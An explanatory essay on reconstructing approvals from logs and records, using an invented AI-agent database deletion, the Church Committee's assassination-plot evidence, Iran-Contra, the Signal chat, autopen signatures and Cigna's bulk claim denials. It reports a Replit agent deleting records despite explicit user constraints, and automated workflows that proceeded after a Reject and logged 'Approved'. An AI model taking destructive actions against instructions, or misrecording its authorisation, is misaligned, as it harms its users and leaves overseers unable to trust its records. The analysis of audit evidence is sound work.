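# Reconstructing who approved an action from logs, messages and audit trails

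## What an approval record is and what it can prove

An approval record is any lasting entry that names a person as having consented to an action, such as initials on a cover sheet, a signed purchase form, or a database row that reads "approved by". Government offices and companies have long kept such records. Software firms now also keep them for AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that use tools to act on someone's behalf. When something goes wrong, auditors, courts and investigators use these records to find out who allowed it.

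An approval entry alone often doesn't show whether the named person made the decision. They may have followed a superior's instruction or approved the action without reviewing it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events, from December 2027 at the earliest, but does not specify which records would settle a claim such as "a person approves every external email".

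### A database deleted at 02:14

The following case is invented. A company runs an agent that clears out old computer systems. At 02:14 one night the agent deletes a database of customer records that the company still needs. The log holds one line about consent:

`02:14 | delete database "customers" | status: approved | approver: engineer`

Two other people contributed to the deletion but don't appear in that line. Earlier the same night, a director had told the engineer by phone to go ahead. Months before, a platform lead (the manager in charge of the company's shared systems) had written the rule on which of the agent's actions need approval. Under that rule, one engineer must approve a deletion, but the agent can copy files or switch off idle machines without approval.

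| When | Recorded chain | Real chain |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | No entry | Platform lead sets the rule: one engineer must approve a deletion |
| Earlier that night | No entry | Director tells the engineer by phone to go ahead |
| When the agent asks | Engineer's account approves | Engineer presses "approve" |
| 02:14 | Agent deletes the database | Agent deletes the database |

The right-hand column is the approval chain, the sequence of people who asked for, cleared and ordered an action, from the highest level involved down to whoever or whatever carried it out. The engineer is the approver of record, the person named as approver in the surviving record. The platform lead is harder to classify, because they knew nothing of the deletion but had decided that a single engineer's click would be enough to permit one.

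The deletion is plausible. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a case from Fortune in which a Replit coding agent deleted 1,206 executive records on the ninth day of a project, although the investor using it had written his key constraints in capital letters.

### The vocabulary of consent

A log is a time-ordered record of events in a system. Programmers keep many logs only to find faults, but an organisation keeps an audit log so that others can check later what happened. The glossary published by NIST, the US standards agency, includes a definition of *audit log* as "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". One of its definitions of *audit trail* is stricter and requires a record sufficient to reconstruct the events around an operation from inception to result. The company's log could count as an audit log, but it isn't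 an audit trail of the decision, because the decision began with a phone call and the log begins with the agent's request.

Approval is the decision that allows an action to proceed. The State Department's *Correspondence Handbook* uses the word in a similar sense for US diplomatic telegrams, where the approving official is the "person appointed to authorize release". When an automated system requests approval, a person's recorded decision to let it act is a human sign-off.

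Clearance is consent from a person whose agreement the others need, or treat as needed, before the action goes ahead. The State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023) separates clearance from responsibility for the action. One office has "the action" and must carry the matter through, while other offices with a substantial interest may concur or dissent. If a dissent stands, the action office must take both the proposal and the dissent to someone senior to both offices. This kind of clearance comes mostly from peers. In the database case it came from a superior, because the engineer could carry out the action and the director agreed beforehand.

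Spoken approval, such as over the phone, can authorise an action as fully as a signature, except in transactions where the law requires a signed writing. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of the US law on acting for someone else, bases an agent's actual authority on any "manifestation" by the principal (the person the agent acts for) that the agent reasonably understands as assent.

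Delegation passes the authority to act from one party to another, whereas clearing an action means agreeing to that act. The engineer delegates by handing the clean-up to the agent, and the agent delegates in turn if it starts a second agent to do the deleting. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and stays responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to software with a graph of who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the human user through the operating company and the main agent to sub-agents and tools.

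Standing authority is permission given in advance for a class of actions, so no one approves each action individually. The Restatement makes the same distinction for consent to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty. Such consent may cover one specific act, or acts of a specified type that belong to the ordinary course of the relationship. The platform lead's rule gave the agent standing authority to copy files but not to delete them. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for AI agents that work with spatial data, has a similar division between a mode for "auto-permit within policy" and one in which a human must authorise the step. When an agent acts under standing authority, an investigator can look only for the person who wrote the rule, because no one approved the individual action.

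Ratification is approval given after the act. Suppose the director had never called, and only directors could approve deletions. The engineer's click would then have authorised nothing, but the director could still adopt the deletion the next morning by signing for it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, which covers purchases by the US government, defines ratification as the approval of an unauthorised commitment by an official who has the authority to give it. DeMott, the Restatement's reporter, explains in *Ratification* that it binds the principal as if the agent had held actual authority at the time. The legal effect would therefore date from 02:14, even though the director decided the next morning. An investigator must establish when the director signed, because an undated ratification looks just like a prior approval.

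In silent acquiescence, a person learns of an act, could object, and does nothing, so there is no signature. American courts differ on how to treat this silence. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, publishes a jury instruction, *Ratification*, that requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the events. Under *Ocean Acc. & Guarantee Corp., Ltd., v. Denner*, however, long silence can raise a presumption of ratification if the principal knew or should have known of the acts and there is no contrary evidence. Acquiescence in a series of acts also indicates authority for similar acts in future, according to the headnote of the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937). If the agent had deleted a database every month while the director read the reports and never complained, the agent could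 have gained something close to standing authority that no one remembered granting.

### Three claims that one line seems to prove

People who read the 02:14 line are apt to take three things from it at once:

- the engineer's account pressed "approve" (the account claim);
- the engineer knew what the action was and decided on it (the decision claim);
- no one more senior was involved (the ceiling claim).

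The line is direct evidence for the account claim, because the software wrote it to record that event. It doesn't prove that the engineer approved, since a colleague using the engineer's unlocked laptop would produce the same line. The word "approved" can also be false. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared what 59 workflows did after an Approve decision and after a Reject decision. The workflows ran on n8n, a tool for chaining automated steps. In four of them, the action that Reject should have stopped went ahead anyway, and one of those four entered its rejection branch and then wrote "Status=Approved". An auditor who saw only that status would mistake a refusal for an approval. The workflows came from a public archive, and the team selected them for approval paths that it could interpret, so the rate is not a reliable estimate for company systems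 in general.

The decision claim needs evidence from outside the log line. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms in a chat window. The log entry for the confirmation shows only that the interface recorded an event under the user's account. A separate authorisation server might also hold a permission that names the recipient and the exact file. Zhao regards this as much better evidence of what the approval covered, but it still would not show what the user understood. Similarly, approval of "delete database customers" is far more specific than approval of "continue clean-up", but the engineer can give either without reading it.

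To support the decision claim, an investigator would want to know what the approval screen displayed, what the engineer opened before pressing the button, and what the engineer wrote or said about it that night. In the *ANASSA* design, the approval record includes the evidence the approver viewed and the version of the plan under approval. This helps, but people open files that they do not read. When a State Department officer clears a matter by phone without the complete document, the clearance page can carry the mark "ok-(subs)", which means consent to the substance but not to the whole text. A plain "ok" marks an ordinary clearance, and "info" does not count as a clearance. The 02:14 line would read "approved" however closely the engineer had looked.

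Agency law also makes consent depend on knowledge. Under the Restatement's loyalty rule, the principal's consent excuses the agent only if the agent has disclosed the material facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to know them. By that standard, approval to "remove unused storage" would hardly cover the loss of live customer records.

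The approval line gives almost no evidence of how high the decision went. It has room for one approver but not for the people that approver consulted. State Department clearance pages have a similar limit because of the clearance procedure. The officer in charge normally presents the document at the lowest appropriate level, gets clearance from only one person in any one office, and lets that office decide whether to refer the matter higher. An "ok" beside a junior officer's name can look the same whether that officer decided alone or first consulted the head of the bureau.

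A short proof by Zhao gives the general reason. If two possible histories leave the same records, a rule that judges claims from the records alone must return the same verdict for both. When a claim is true in one history and false in the other, "supported" would be wrong in one and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other. A sound rule, meaning one that returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false, must therefore return "undecidable". For the deletion, the engineer decides alone in one history, and the director phones first in the other. The log line is identical in both, so no one can tell from it whether the director took part.

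The absence of a senior name is evidence that no senior person was involved only to the extent that their involvement would have left an entry, and the company's approval log was not built to record phone calls. Zhao holds that a verdict of violation can rest on a missing item only if the record that should contain it is complete for the period.

### Two directions of error

An approval record can understate how high up approval went. The director's call is an example of unrecorded clearance, which is consent from someone above the approver of record that leaves no trace in the official record. This can happen by accident, because people phone each other at night, or by design, so that a senior figure can later deny having known (plausible denial). An inquiry that relied on the 02:14 entry would trace the approval only as far as the engineer.

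The record can also overstate how much anyone decided. If the engineer pressed "approve" without reading the request, the approval is nominal, because the engineer did not consider the action. More approvals do not necessarily help. Huang imagines a record that shows forty-seven approvals from a user but not where the approved steps lead. That user may have considered each step without considering the outcome.

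The same line can contain both errors, and correcting one can expose the other. Once an investigator learns of the phone call, the director replaces the engineer at the top of the chain. The call also gives a reason to doubt that the engineer weighed the decision, since a director had already agreed. The director may have assumed that the engineer would check what the agent was about to delete. If both are true, the two people consented without looking at the name of the database.

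## Higher-level clearance that is never written down

In the database case a director cleared the deletion by phone, and the company's log had no field for the call. A senior person's consent can drop out of the record in other ways too:

- A senior official agrees in a meeting, and nobody writes it down.
- Someone does write it down, but in a euphemism such as "get rid of him", which could mean a killing or a dismissal.
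- A committee takes the decision so that the leader doesn't have to, and the paper trail ends with the committee.
- The leader gives the order straight to the person who will carry it out, and the usual approving body never hears of it.
- An old general permission seems to cover the new act, so nobody asks again.
- The approval goes out in a message that later deletes itself.
- The form has one line for an approver, and a junior person fills it in.

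An approval may be missing from the record because of design, haste or habit. Someone may use the phone or vague wording so that no one can later trace the decision to a superior. Others may intend to record an approval but never get round to it, or may not think of a quick "fine by me" as something to record. Other gaps in the record can help distinguish these causes. If a minute-taker wrote up routine business in full and left out only the dangerous items, the omission was probably deliberate. Habit is more likely when trivial and important business are both missing.

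### The formal route for covert action

The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) is one of the fullest public studies of deliberate omissions from the record. The US Senate committee, chaired by Senator Frank Church, examined American involvement in plots against Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, Fidel Castro of Cuba, Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam and René Schneider, a Chilean general. It investigated whether anyone had authorised assassination and, if so, at what level.

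Covert action is activity abroad that a government conceals so that it can deny responsibility. From 1955, the Special Group was formally responsible for approving the CIA's covert action. The group was a subcommittee of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military policy. According to the Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, its members were the president's national security assistant, the Director of Central Intelligence, and one senior official each from the Defense and State Departments. They had to consider whether a proposal would work and whether it was "proper". The chairman usually decided which projects the president should see. The group became the 303 Committee in 1964 and the 40 Committee in 1970.

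Proposals normally started in a CIA station abroad or a regional division at headquarters. The Deputy Director for Plans, who ran covert operations, could approve cheap and low-risk projects within the agency, while very costly or risky ones went to the Director. Covert action needed the Special Group's approval as well.

Officials did not always follow this route. A 1967 internal CIA memorandum described the procedures from 1955 to 1963 as "somewhat cloudy" and dependent on the Director's value judgments. CIA officials chose not to tell the Special Group about a plot to kill Castro with the help of gangsters. The agency also assigned one senior officer to develop an ability to assassinate. This assignment was outside the group's review, though the officer answered to an enlarged version of the group on other matters.

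### Plausible denial

Plausible denial originally meant running an operation so that, if it came to light, the United States could credibly deny any part in it. The Church Committee found that officials had extended the doctrine to hide decisions by the president and his senior staff. Subordinates withheld information from their superiors so that the superiors could deny knowledge. The Special Group and its successors served as "circuit breakers" so that presidents would not have to consider covert action in the Oval Office.

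Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's covert operations and later the whole agency, said in testimony quoted in the Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions* that he and his colleagues felt they "were hired out to keep those things out of the oval office". A senator asked him about Henry II, who is supposed to have wondered aloud who would rid him of Thomas Becket and left his listeners to draw their own conclusion. Helms agreed that a modern president might say something similar and that a CIA director might take it as authorisation.

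The committee thought the extended doctrine absurd because it requires a president to know too little to be responsible, yet understand enough from hints to make the decision. The president may also miss a veiled request for approval, or a subordinate may mistake an angry remark for an order.

The Castro plots show how differently officials could read the same words. John McCone, Director of Central Intelligence from 1961, wrote in 1967 that phrases such as "dispose of Castro" had meant replacing the Cuban government. Helms, who worked under McCone, took such language as authority to kill. Helms's assistant, George McManus, testified that it had never occurred to him to read it that way. After a meeting in August 1962 at which someone raised the assassination of Cuban leaders, McCone said he had objected at once. William Harvey, who was then running the gangster plot, seems to have been unsure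 whether McCone objected to assassination or only to putting the subject in writing.

Euphemism therefore makes the minutes hard to interpret. "Removal" in a cable may conceal an order to kill, but an investigator who always reads it that way will infer assassination plots that nobody intended. The CIA's inspector general likewise observed in 1967 that the speakers might not have meant what they seemed to say.

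### The evidence on Lumumba

Patrice Lumumba became premier of the Congo around the time of its independence from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Officials in Washington feared his popular appeal and thought he leaned towards the Soviet Union. By late September a CIA scientist had brought poison to the agency's station in Leopoldville, the capital, with instructions to kill Lumumba. The Church Committee found it clear that Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, had authorised the plot, but it could not settle whether President Eisenhower had.

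The trail begins with an NSC meeting, most likely the one on 18 August 1960. Robert Johnson, a member of the NSC staff, was there to take notes. Fifteen years later he testified that Eisenhower had said something that "came across to me as an order for the assassination of Lumumba". Johnson remembered being shocked but could not recall the president's words. Nobody at the meeting discussed the remark.

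Johnson's memorandum of the meeting contains no order to kill anyone. It does record Eisenhower calling the idea of the United Nations being forced out of the Congo "simply inconceivable" and complaining of "one man forcing us out", meaning Lumumba.

Johnson recalled asking a senior colleague how to handle the president's statement in his memorandum, and thought it "quite likely" that he had used a euphemism or left the statement out. The colleague was probably Marion Boggs, acting head of the NSC staff that day. Boggs did not remember the conversation, but said he would almost certainly have told Johnson to omit such a matter. James Lay, who normally held the post, confirmed that the minutes would contain no reference at all to some highly sensitive subjects. Omitting such matters seems to have been a practice that the record-keepers understood and could describe, so the statement's absence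 from these minutes is weak evidence that the president did not make it.

Johnson's testimony doesn't establish that Eisenhower gave the order, and Johnson himself called it "a clue, rather than precise evidence". He said he later had doubts, because Eisenhower rarely announced decisions in NSC meetings and the remark might have concerned a political move against Lumumba. He also could not tell from the records which of two meetings he was remembering. The committee thought 18 August more likely than 7 September, partly because the August memorandum has fifteen pages on the Congo and related African problems, while the September one has two pages on the Congo.

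The next clue comes from a week later, on 25 August, when the Special Group heard about CIA plans to bring Lumumba down through a vote of no confidence. Gordon Gray, the president's national security assistant, said his "associates" had extremely strong feelings about the need for very straightforward action, and wondered whether the plans went far enough. Dulles replied he had taken the comments seriously. The group then agreed not to rule out "consideration" of anything that might help in "getting rid of Lumumba".

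Gray and Thomas Parrott, the group's secretary, both testified that "associates" was a euphemism for Eisenhower, used to protect his ability to deny involvement. But Parrott also maintained that his minutes recorded the actual language of the meetings, without euphemism on extremely sensitive matters. The two statements are consistent if Gray himself said "associates" in the meeting, because accurate minutes would then have included the euphemism.

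On 26 August Dulles cabled the CIA's station officer in Leopoldville and signed the cable himself, which was relatively rare. He wrote that people "in high quarters" had concluded that the result would be chaos at best if Lumumba stayed in office, and that his removal must be "an urgent and prime objective". The cable gave the officer wider authority, including for "more aggressive action" if it could stay covert, and up to $100,000 for urgent programmes that he had no time to refer to headquarters. Dulles added that someone at a "competent level" in the State Department had seen and approved the cable. If the ambassador didn't wish to be consulted, the officer could act on his own authority when time was short.

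The cable does not mention killing. A week earlier Richard Bissell, the Deputy Director for Plans, had authorised an operation to replace Lumumba with a pro-Western group, and "removal" could refer to that. But Bissell testified that he believed the cable was a roundabout way of saying that the president wanted Lumumba dead. Bronson Tweedy, head of the CIA's Africa Division, agreed that it covered removal by any means, including assassination, although he thought the $100,000 was probably for political work.

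On 21 September Dulles told the NSC, with Eisenhower present, that Lumumba remained a grave danger as long as he was "not disposed of". Five days later the scientist, whom the committee called Joseph Scheider, delivered the poison in Leopoldville. The station officer testified that Scheider told him the order came from the president.

Several CIA witnesses thus believed that Eisenhower had approved the plot. It matters where each of them got the idea.

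| Witness | Belief about the president | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Station officer | Eisenhower ordered the killing | What Scheider told him, and cables that never named the president |
| Scheider | The plot had presidential authority | Bissell's phrase "highest authority", and a briefing by Tweedy and his deputy |
| Tweedy | Approval came from the highest level, though he found it hard to say whether from Eisenhower himself | Talks with Bissell, and Dulles's cable |
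| Bissell | Eisenhower authorised it | Inference from the cable and the minutes, with no direct memory of being told |
| Johnson | He heard what seemed to be an order | Eisenhower's remark at the NSC meeting |

The CIA witnesses corroborate one another less than their number suggests, because their beliefs trace back to Bissell and the cable, and so to Dulles. Only Johnson's account comes from outside this chain. Dulles and Eisenhower both died in 1969, so neither could testify.

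But Gray and Andrew Goodpaster, who handled national security on Eisenhower's staff, testified that they knew of no presidential order for an assassination or even any consideration of one, and Goodpaster was confident that he would have known and remembered. The president's son John, who also worked in the White House, said his father wouldn't have plotted anything so nasty in front of the 21 people at the September meeting. Gray added that the CIA would have exceeded its authority if it had mounted an assassination without a specific order. These men had reasons to protect Eisenhower, but they also had better access to him than anyone in the CIA chain except Dulles.

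The committee set out four explanations for the silence of the NSC records:

- Eisenhower gave the order, and the staff left it out.
- Eisenhower spoke in general terms, intending Dulles to take this as permission.
- Eisenhower did not intend a killing, but Dulles thought that he had authority for one.
- Eisenhower approved planning for an assassination and kept the final decision for himself.

The committee concluded that the sequence of events supported a "reasonable inference" that Eisenhower had authorised the plot, but it made no finding because of contrary testimony and unclear minutes. Nobody used the poison. Lumumba died in the breakaway province of Katanga, on 17 January 1961 according to a UN investigation, and the committee found no evidence of American involvement in his death.

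### Chile and the order that bypassed the committee

Ten years later, a presidential order did survive on paper, because Helms, who received it, took notes. On 15 September 1970 President Nixon told him to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile and instructed the CIA not to consult the 40 Committee. That committee's files are therefore the wrong place to look for the authority behind the coup plotting. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, considers Helms's handwritten notes the best-known record of the CIA's covert operations in Chile.

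Nixon's order left unclear who approved each later step. Chilean plotters backed by the CIA wanted to kidnap General Schneider, who stood in the way of a coup, and he died as a result of a kidnapping attempt on 22 October. The Church Committee found several CIA memoranda describing contacts with the White House up to 15 October. For the following week it found no substantive memoranda, only a calendar entry showing at least one contact. The Committee thought the lack of memoranda might reflect a real drop in communication, but left the question open.

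The senators were also working from incomplete files. The administration had assured them that it had produced all the relevant evidence, but they noted that more conclusive material might still exist. According to the National Security Archive, the government withheld several records. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had transcripts of his phone calls with Nixon, Helms and others, and concealed them from the investigators. The White House held back Helms's notes of an NSC meeting on 6 November 1970, in which Nixon says that the United States should bring Allende down if there is a way to do it. These records show that top officials were involved in the wider campaign against Allende, although that alone doesn't prove that Nixon or Kissinger approved the steps in the week before the kidnapping.

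The Church Committee considered all the plots together and could not tell whether they had been secretly authorised or not authorised at all. A president might have given an order and, as plausible denial intended, left no trace of the order itself. Or control might have been so loose that CIA officers could plan an assassination without express authority from above. Both would leave the same conflicting testimony and vague minutes, so this is a real instance of the problem in Zhao's proof.

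### Whether records tend to understate

These cases suggest a more general argument:

1. Senior people are more likely than junior ones to give a sensitive approval orally.
2. They gain when no record of the approval exists.
3. Their subordinates protect them by leaving it out.
4. Records of sensitive actions therefore tend to place the approval lower than it really was.

The claim about oral approval fits the evidence from Washington, though nobody has shown that it holds more widely. Nixon gave Helms his instruction in person. Douglas Dillon, the second most senior official at the State Department in 1960, remembered a Pentagon meeting that summer at which someone briefly raised assassinating Lumumba. He thought it unlikely that anyone took or kept formal notes, because the group was small and ad hoc. But the committee did not compare this with how often junior officials also settled things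 orally. In routine business, seniority can have the opposite effect. CIA procedure sent the most expensive projects to the Director for approval, so the more a project cost, the more senior the name on the approval should have been.

Senior people gain from silence mainly when an action fails or causes a scandal. If it goes well, they may want the credit. They may also want a record that clears them. On 29 May 1961, the day before dissidents killed Trujillo, President Kennedy cabled the American representative in the Dominican Republic that the United States could not condone assassination as a matter of general policy. He also promised to recognise the dissidents if they succeeded and set up a provisional government. One reading the Church Committee considered was that the cable was meant to head off a charge of shared responsibility. A message like this from a senior official may therefore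 be designed to mislead.

There is good evidence that subordinates shielded their superiors. Dillon thought it plausible that Dulles would act on implicit authority, because Dulles felt strongly that the president should not be directly involved in such things and was willing to take the responsibility himself. But a subordinate who expects blame also has good reason to protect himself by keeping proof that the order came from above. Helms's notes from September 1970 preserved such proof, whatever his motive for taking them.

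A stronger objection is that subordinates sometimes act alone and claim clearance later. In that case a record with no senior name is accurate, and an investigator who looks for a hidden approver is mistaken. The Church Committee found considerable evidence for this. Bissell discussed Cuba with officials of two administrations and never told them that the CIA was trying to kill Castro. In May 1962 CIA officials told Attorney General Robert Kennedy about the gangster plot as if it had ended. Helms learned that Kennedy had been misled and did not correct him. In Chile, middle-level CIA officers had machine guns delivered to military plotters without consulting even the officer in charge of the programme.

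Their explanations also did not fit together well. Harvey testified that in April 1962 it was too early to tell McCone about the gangster plot, and that by August it was too late because he had decided to end it. He and Helms also argued that they didn't need to ask McCone because Dulles had approved the project before McCone took over. The committee called this "floating authorization" and rejected it, because a new director might judge the matter differently. This kind of standing authority is weak because the person relying on it also decides how far it extends.

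Bissell thought Dulles would have told Eisenhower and Kennedy about the Castro plots in roundabout terms. The committee refused to adopt this as a finding because it would have had to assume that Dulles knew about the plots, that he went privately to both presidents, and that both understood his hints. Helms testified that plausible denial forbade that kind of private approach.

The objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. In secret operations, where people expect to have to deny things, a missing senior name is poor evidence that no senior person agreed, and no evidence that one did. The Castro plots show how easily a subordinate can assume approval that the record doesn't show. The timing of the evidence helps to distinguish the cases. The Special Group's minutes recorded Gray's message about the president's feelings a month before the poison reached Leopoldville, whereas the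 supposed presidential approval of the Castro plots rests on what Bissell guessed long afterwards. It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary companies and offices, since the committee studied operations in which secrecy was essential.

### Written findings and the Iran-Contra test

Congress began to close the gap in December 1974, shortly before the Church Committee started work. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment barred the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found each operation important to national security and reported it to committees of Congress. The president's decision is known as a finding, and the CIA could no longer lawfully proceed without one. But the amendment did not expressly require a written finding.

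The weakness showed in the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials under President Reagan secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In November 1985 the CIA helped ship missiles to Iran without a presidential finding. When John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, learned of the shipment, he insisted on a finding. The CIA's general counsel drafted one that also purported to ratify what officials had already done. John Poindexter, who became national security adviser that December, later told Congress that Reagan had signed it and that he himself had torn up the signed copy in November 1986 because it would have embarrassed the president politically.

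The finding ratified the shipment after the fact but was presented as an authorisation. It was a late record of a real clearance if Reagan had agreed to the shipment beforehand; otherwise, it gave the CIA's action an authority it had lacked at the time. No one could tell which was true from the text alone, and the signed text no longer existed after November 1986.

The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1991, which Congress passed in response, requires the president to put findings in writing. In an emergency the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision in writing at the time, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise a covert action that has already taken place. It must name each government agency with a significant part in the operation, which makes it harder to run a second channel through an unnamed agency.

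The law cannot make a president write anything down. If a president approves an operation with a nod, there is still no finding, and its absence proves that the operation lacked lawful authority but doesn't show whether the president approved it. The requirement for a written finding does counter the habit of shielding superiors, because an officer who goes ahead on a hint now carries the legal risk and so has a reason to demand a signature, as McMahon did.

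### Messages that delete themselves

The 1991 Act excludes traditional military activities from covert action, so an openly acknowledged air strike needs no finding. The record of who cleared it depends on ordinary rules about keeping official papers. The American strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen on 15 March 2025 showed how easily those rules can fail when officials use a messaging app.

About two hours before the strikes began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted details of their timing to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The group had 19 members, including the editor-in-chief of *The Atlantic*, whom the president's national security adviser had invited. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, later asked for a copy of Hegseth's Signal messages from around that day. A senior official told the investigators that Hegseth had declined to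 give them direct access to his phone. The department supplied a partial copy without the messages about the strikes, which had been automatically deleted under a setting one participant had chosen. Hegseth also declined an interview and sent a written statement. The investigators had to use the transcript published by *The Atlantic* for a full record of the chat.

Pentagon rules require anyone who sends official business from an unofficial account to copy the message to an official account at the time or forward it there within 20 days. The department took its partial copy of the chat on 27 March, twelve days after the strikes, and the strike messages were already gone. A deletion timer can therefore destroy a message before the deadline for saving it. The inspector general concluded that Hegseth and his office had not retained the conversations as federal law and department policy required.

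The investigators were examining how Hegseth handled information, not who had approved the strikes, but the chat's timer deleted messages regardless of their content. A clearance sent there would have disappeared from the department's records too, and its text would have survived only because the group happened to include a journalist.

Defense One (2025) reported that the inspector general found Hegseth had broken the department's rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app to send nonpublic information, although Hegseth's spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration". The inspector general accepted that Hegseth had the authority to decide whether the information needed classification, but that authority is separate from his duty to keep the messages.

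Habit probably explains part of this. According to News From The States, eight officials told the investigators that Hegseth had created several Signal groups in which he and others allegedly discussed official business. The inspector general made no recommendation about Signal in the report on Hegseth, because the records problem was "a DoD-wide issue". In a companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) drew on seven of its earlier reports, from 2021 through 2024, and recommended changes across the department.

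Necessity is a weaker explanation. Department policy permits unapproved apps only when official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable, among other conditions. Hegseth had a secure room at home and an aide whose job was to connect him to other senior officials. He held several classified conversations from that room on the day of the strikes.

A timer also makes it harder to tell whether someone meant to keep a subject off the record. The NSC's note-takers left out particular subjects because they were sensitive, and that selectiveness is evidence of intent. Signal deletes lunch plans and attack orders in the same way, so an investigator can't infer motive from which messages are missing. The investigator would have to ask who set the timer, when, and what they expected the group to discuss.

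## Recorded approvals that no one really decided

Even a complete record misleads if it includes a nominal approval, meaning one the named person gave without considering the action. The signature may be genuine, and the clerk or software may have logged it correctly.

An investigator can test for a nominal approval with three questions about the person named:

- Did the action reach them, in a form that identified it?
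- Did they have the time and the information to judge it?
- Could they refuse, and would a refusal have stopped the action?

An approval is nominal if the approver never learned of the action. Whether they had enough time and information to decide is a matter of degree, and depends on the action. A purchasing manager can judge an order for printer paper in three seconds, but not a warehouse lease.

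An approver may also lack the power to refuse. An officer who reads the whole file, objects, and has to sign anyway has considered the action, so the approval isn't nominal in the strict sense. But the signature still doesn't show who made the decision. Approvers likewise had no veto in Deng and colleagues' workflows, which carried on even after a Reject decision.

The questions are better at exposing a nominal approval than at ruling one out. Someone with the full file and enough time can still sign without reading, so three favourable answers show only that the approver had the opportunity to decide. The answers also depend on what counts as "the action". A person may have thought hard about a policy but never seen the individual case that someone later recorded them as approving.

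### Cables over the secretary's name

Cables from State Department headquarters go out under the secretary of state's name, and an embassy's cables go out under the ambassador's. The name shows that the message carries the authority of the office. The official who authorised its release is usually much more junior and is identified separately in the department's drafting information.

This convention caused a public dispute in April 2013, after five Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives reported on the September 2012 attack on the American mission in Benghazi, Libya, which killed Ambassador Christopher Stevens and three other Americans. They cited a cable about security staffing in Libya, sent in April 2012 under the name of Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state. One of the chairmen, Darrell Issa, said on television that she had denied security over her own signature.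 Clinton had testified in January 2013 that the requests for more security never reached her. Glenn Kessler, a fact-checker at *The Washington Post*, gave Issa's statement his worst rating, because the secretary's name at the foot of a cable does not show that the secretary has read it.

Clinton also told Congress that about 1.43 million cables a year came to the department addressed to her, or nearly 4,000 a day. No one could read that many, and no one in the department thinks the secretary does. People who know the custom therefore understand that a cable signature is only a nominal approval, but Issa read it as a personal decision.

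Kessler's point also means that the name on a cable doesn't rule out the secretary's involvement, since a cable she rewrote line by line would go out over the same name as one she had never heard of. To show that Clinton had seen the April cable, an investigator would need other evidence, such as a routing list that includes her office, a briefing note, or a reply from her staff.

### The autopen inquiry

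An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink. In 2005 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded that a president may sign a bill by telling a subordinate to affix his signature, as long as the president makes the decision to sign. On this view, an approval signed by machine can still record a real decision. A president can also sign a stack of papers by hand without reading them, so a handwritten signature isn't proof that he considered what he approved.

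In 2025 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee investigated whether President Biden's aides had used the autopen for decisions he never made. In its October report, *The Biden Autopen Presidency*, the majority found that aides had concealed a decline in Biden's faculties and that the White House had kept poor records of who authorised the machine's use. The majority declared that it considered void any executive action signed by autopen without a written approval made at the time and traceable to Biden's own consent, and it asked the Justice Department to investigate. A congressional committee can't annul a pardon, so the declaration had no legal force of its own.

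Biden had already said in June that he made the decisions of his presidency, including those on pardons, executive orders and legislation, and that any suggestion otherwise was ridiculous and false. After the report appeared, his spokesman said that the inquiry had confirmed this. Biden clearly has an interest in saying so, but the committee's evidence about his health and the state of the paperwork does not show that any particular document went out without his agreement.

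The most useful evidence comes from the clemency decisions of Biden's last weeks in office. On 17 January 2025 he commuted the sentences of nearly 2,500 people convicted of nonviolent drug offences. He told *The New York Times* that July that he had made every clemency decision orally, and that his staff used the autopen because there were so many documents. The newspaper also reported that for large groups he had approved the criteria, not each name. Officials then made small changes to the lists as they received new information about individual prisoners, and the staff ran the final version through the autopen without going back to him.

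If that account is right, Biden set the criteria but never considered most of the prisoners who met them, so his approval of those individual cases was nominal. This resembles standing authority, except that each document looks like a separate presidential act. Whether it is objectionable depends on how much judgment was left to the staff. They would need little to apply a rule such as "everyone serving more than ten years for this offence", but would have to make nearly all the judgments themselves if the rule were "everyone who deserves it".

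For a smaller group of pardons on the night of 19 January, the written trail consists of an aide's summary of what Biden had decided in a meeting, followed by an email in the name of his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, clearly approving the use of the autopen. The email is only second-hand evidence of Biden's own decision, and its value depends on how accurate the aide's summary was.

### Cigna's bulk denials

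By his own account, Biden at least decided the policy behind the group pardons and commutations. At Cigna, a large American health insurer, doctors may not have considered the claims at all. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, which checked the procedure on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the two didn't match, the software put the claim in a batch for denial, and a company doctor signed off the batch. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off fifty claims took about ten seconds.

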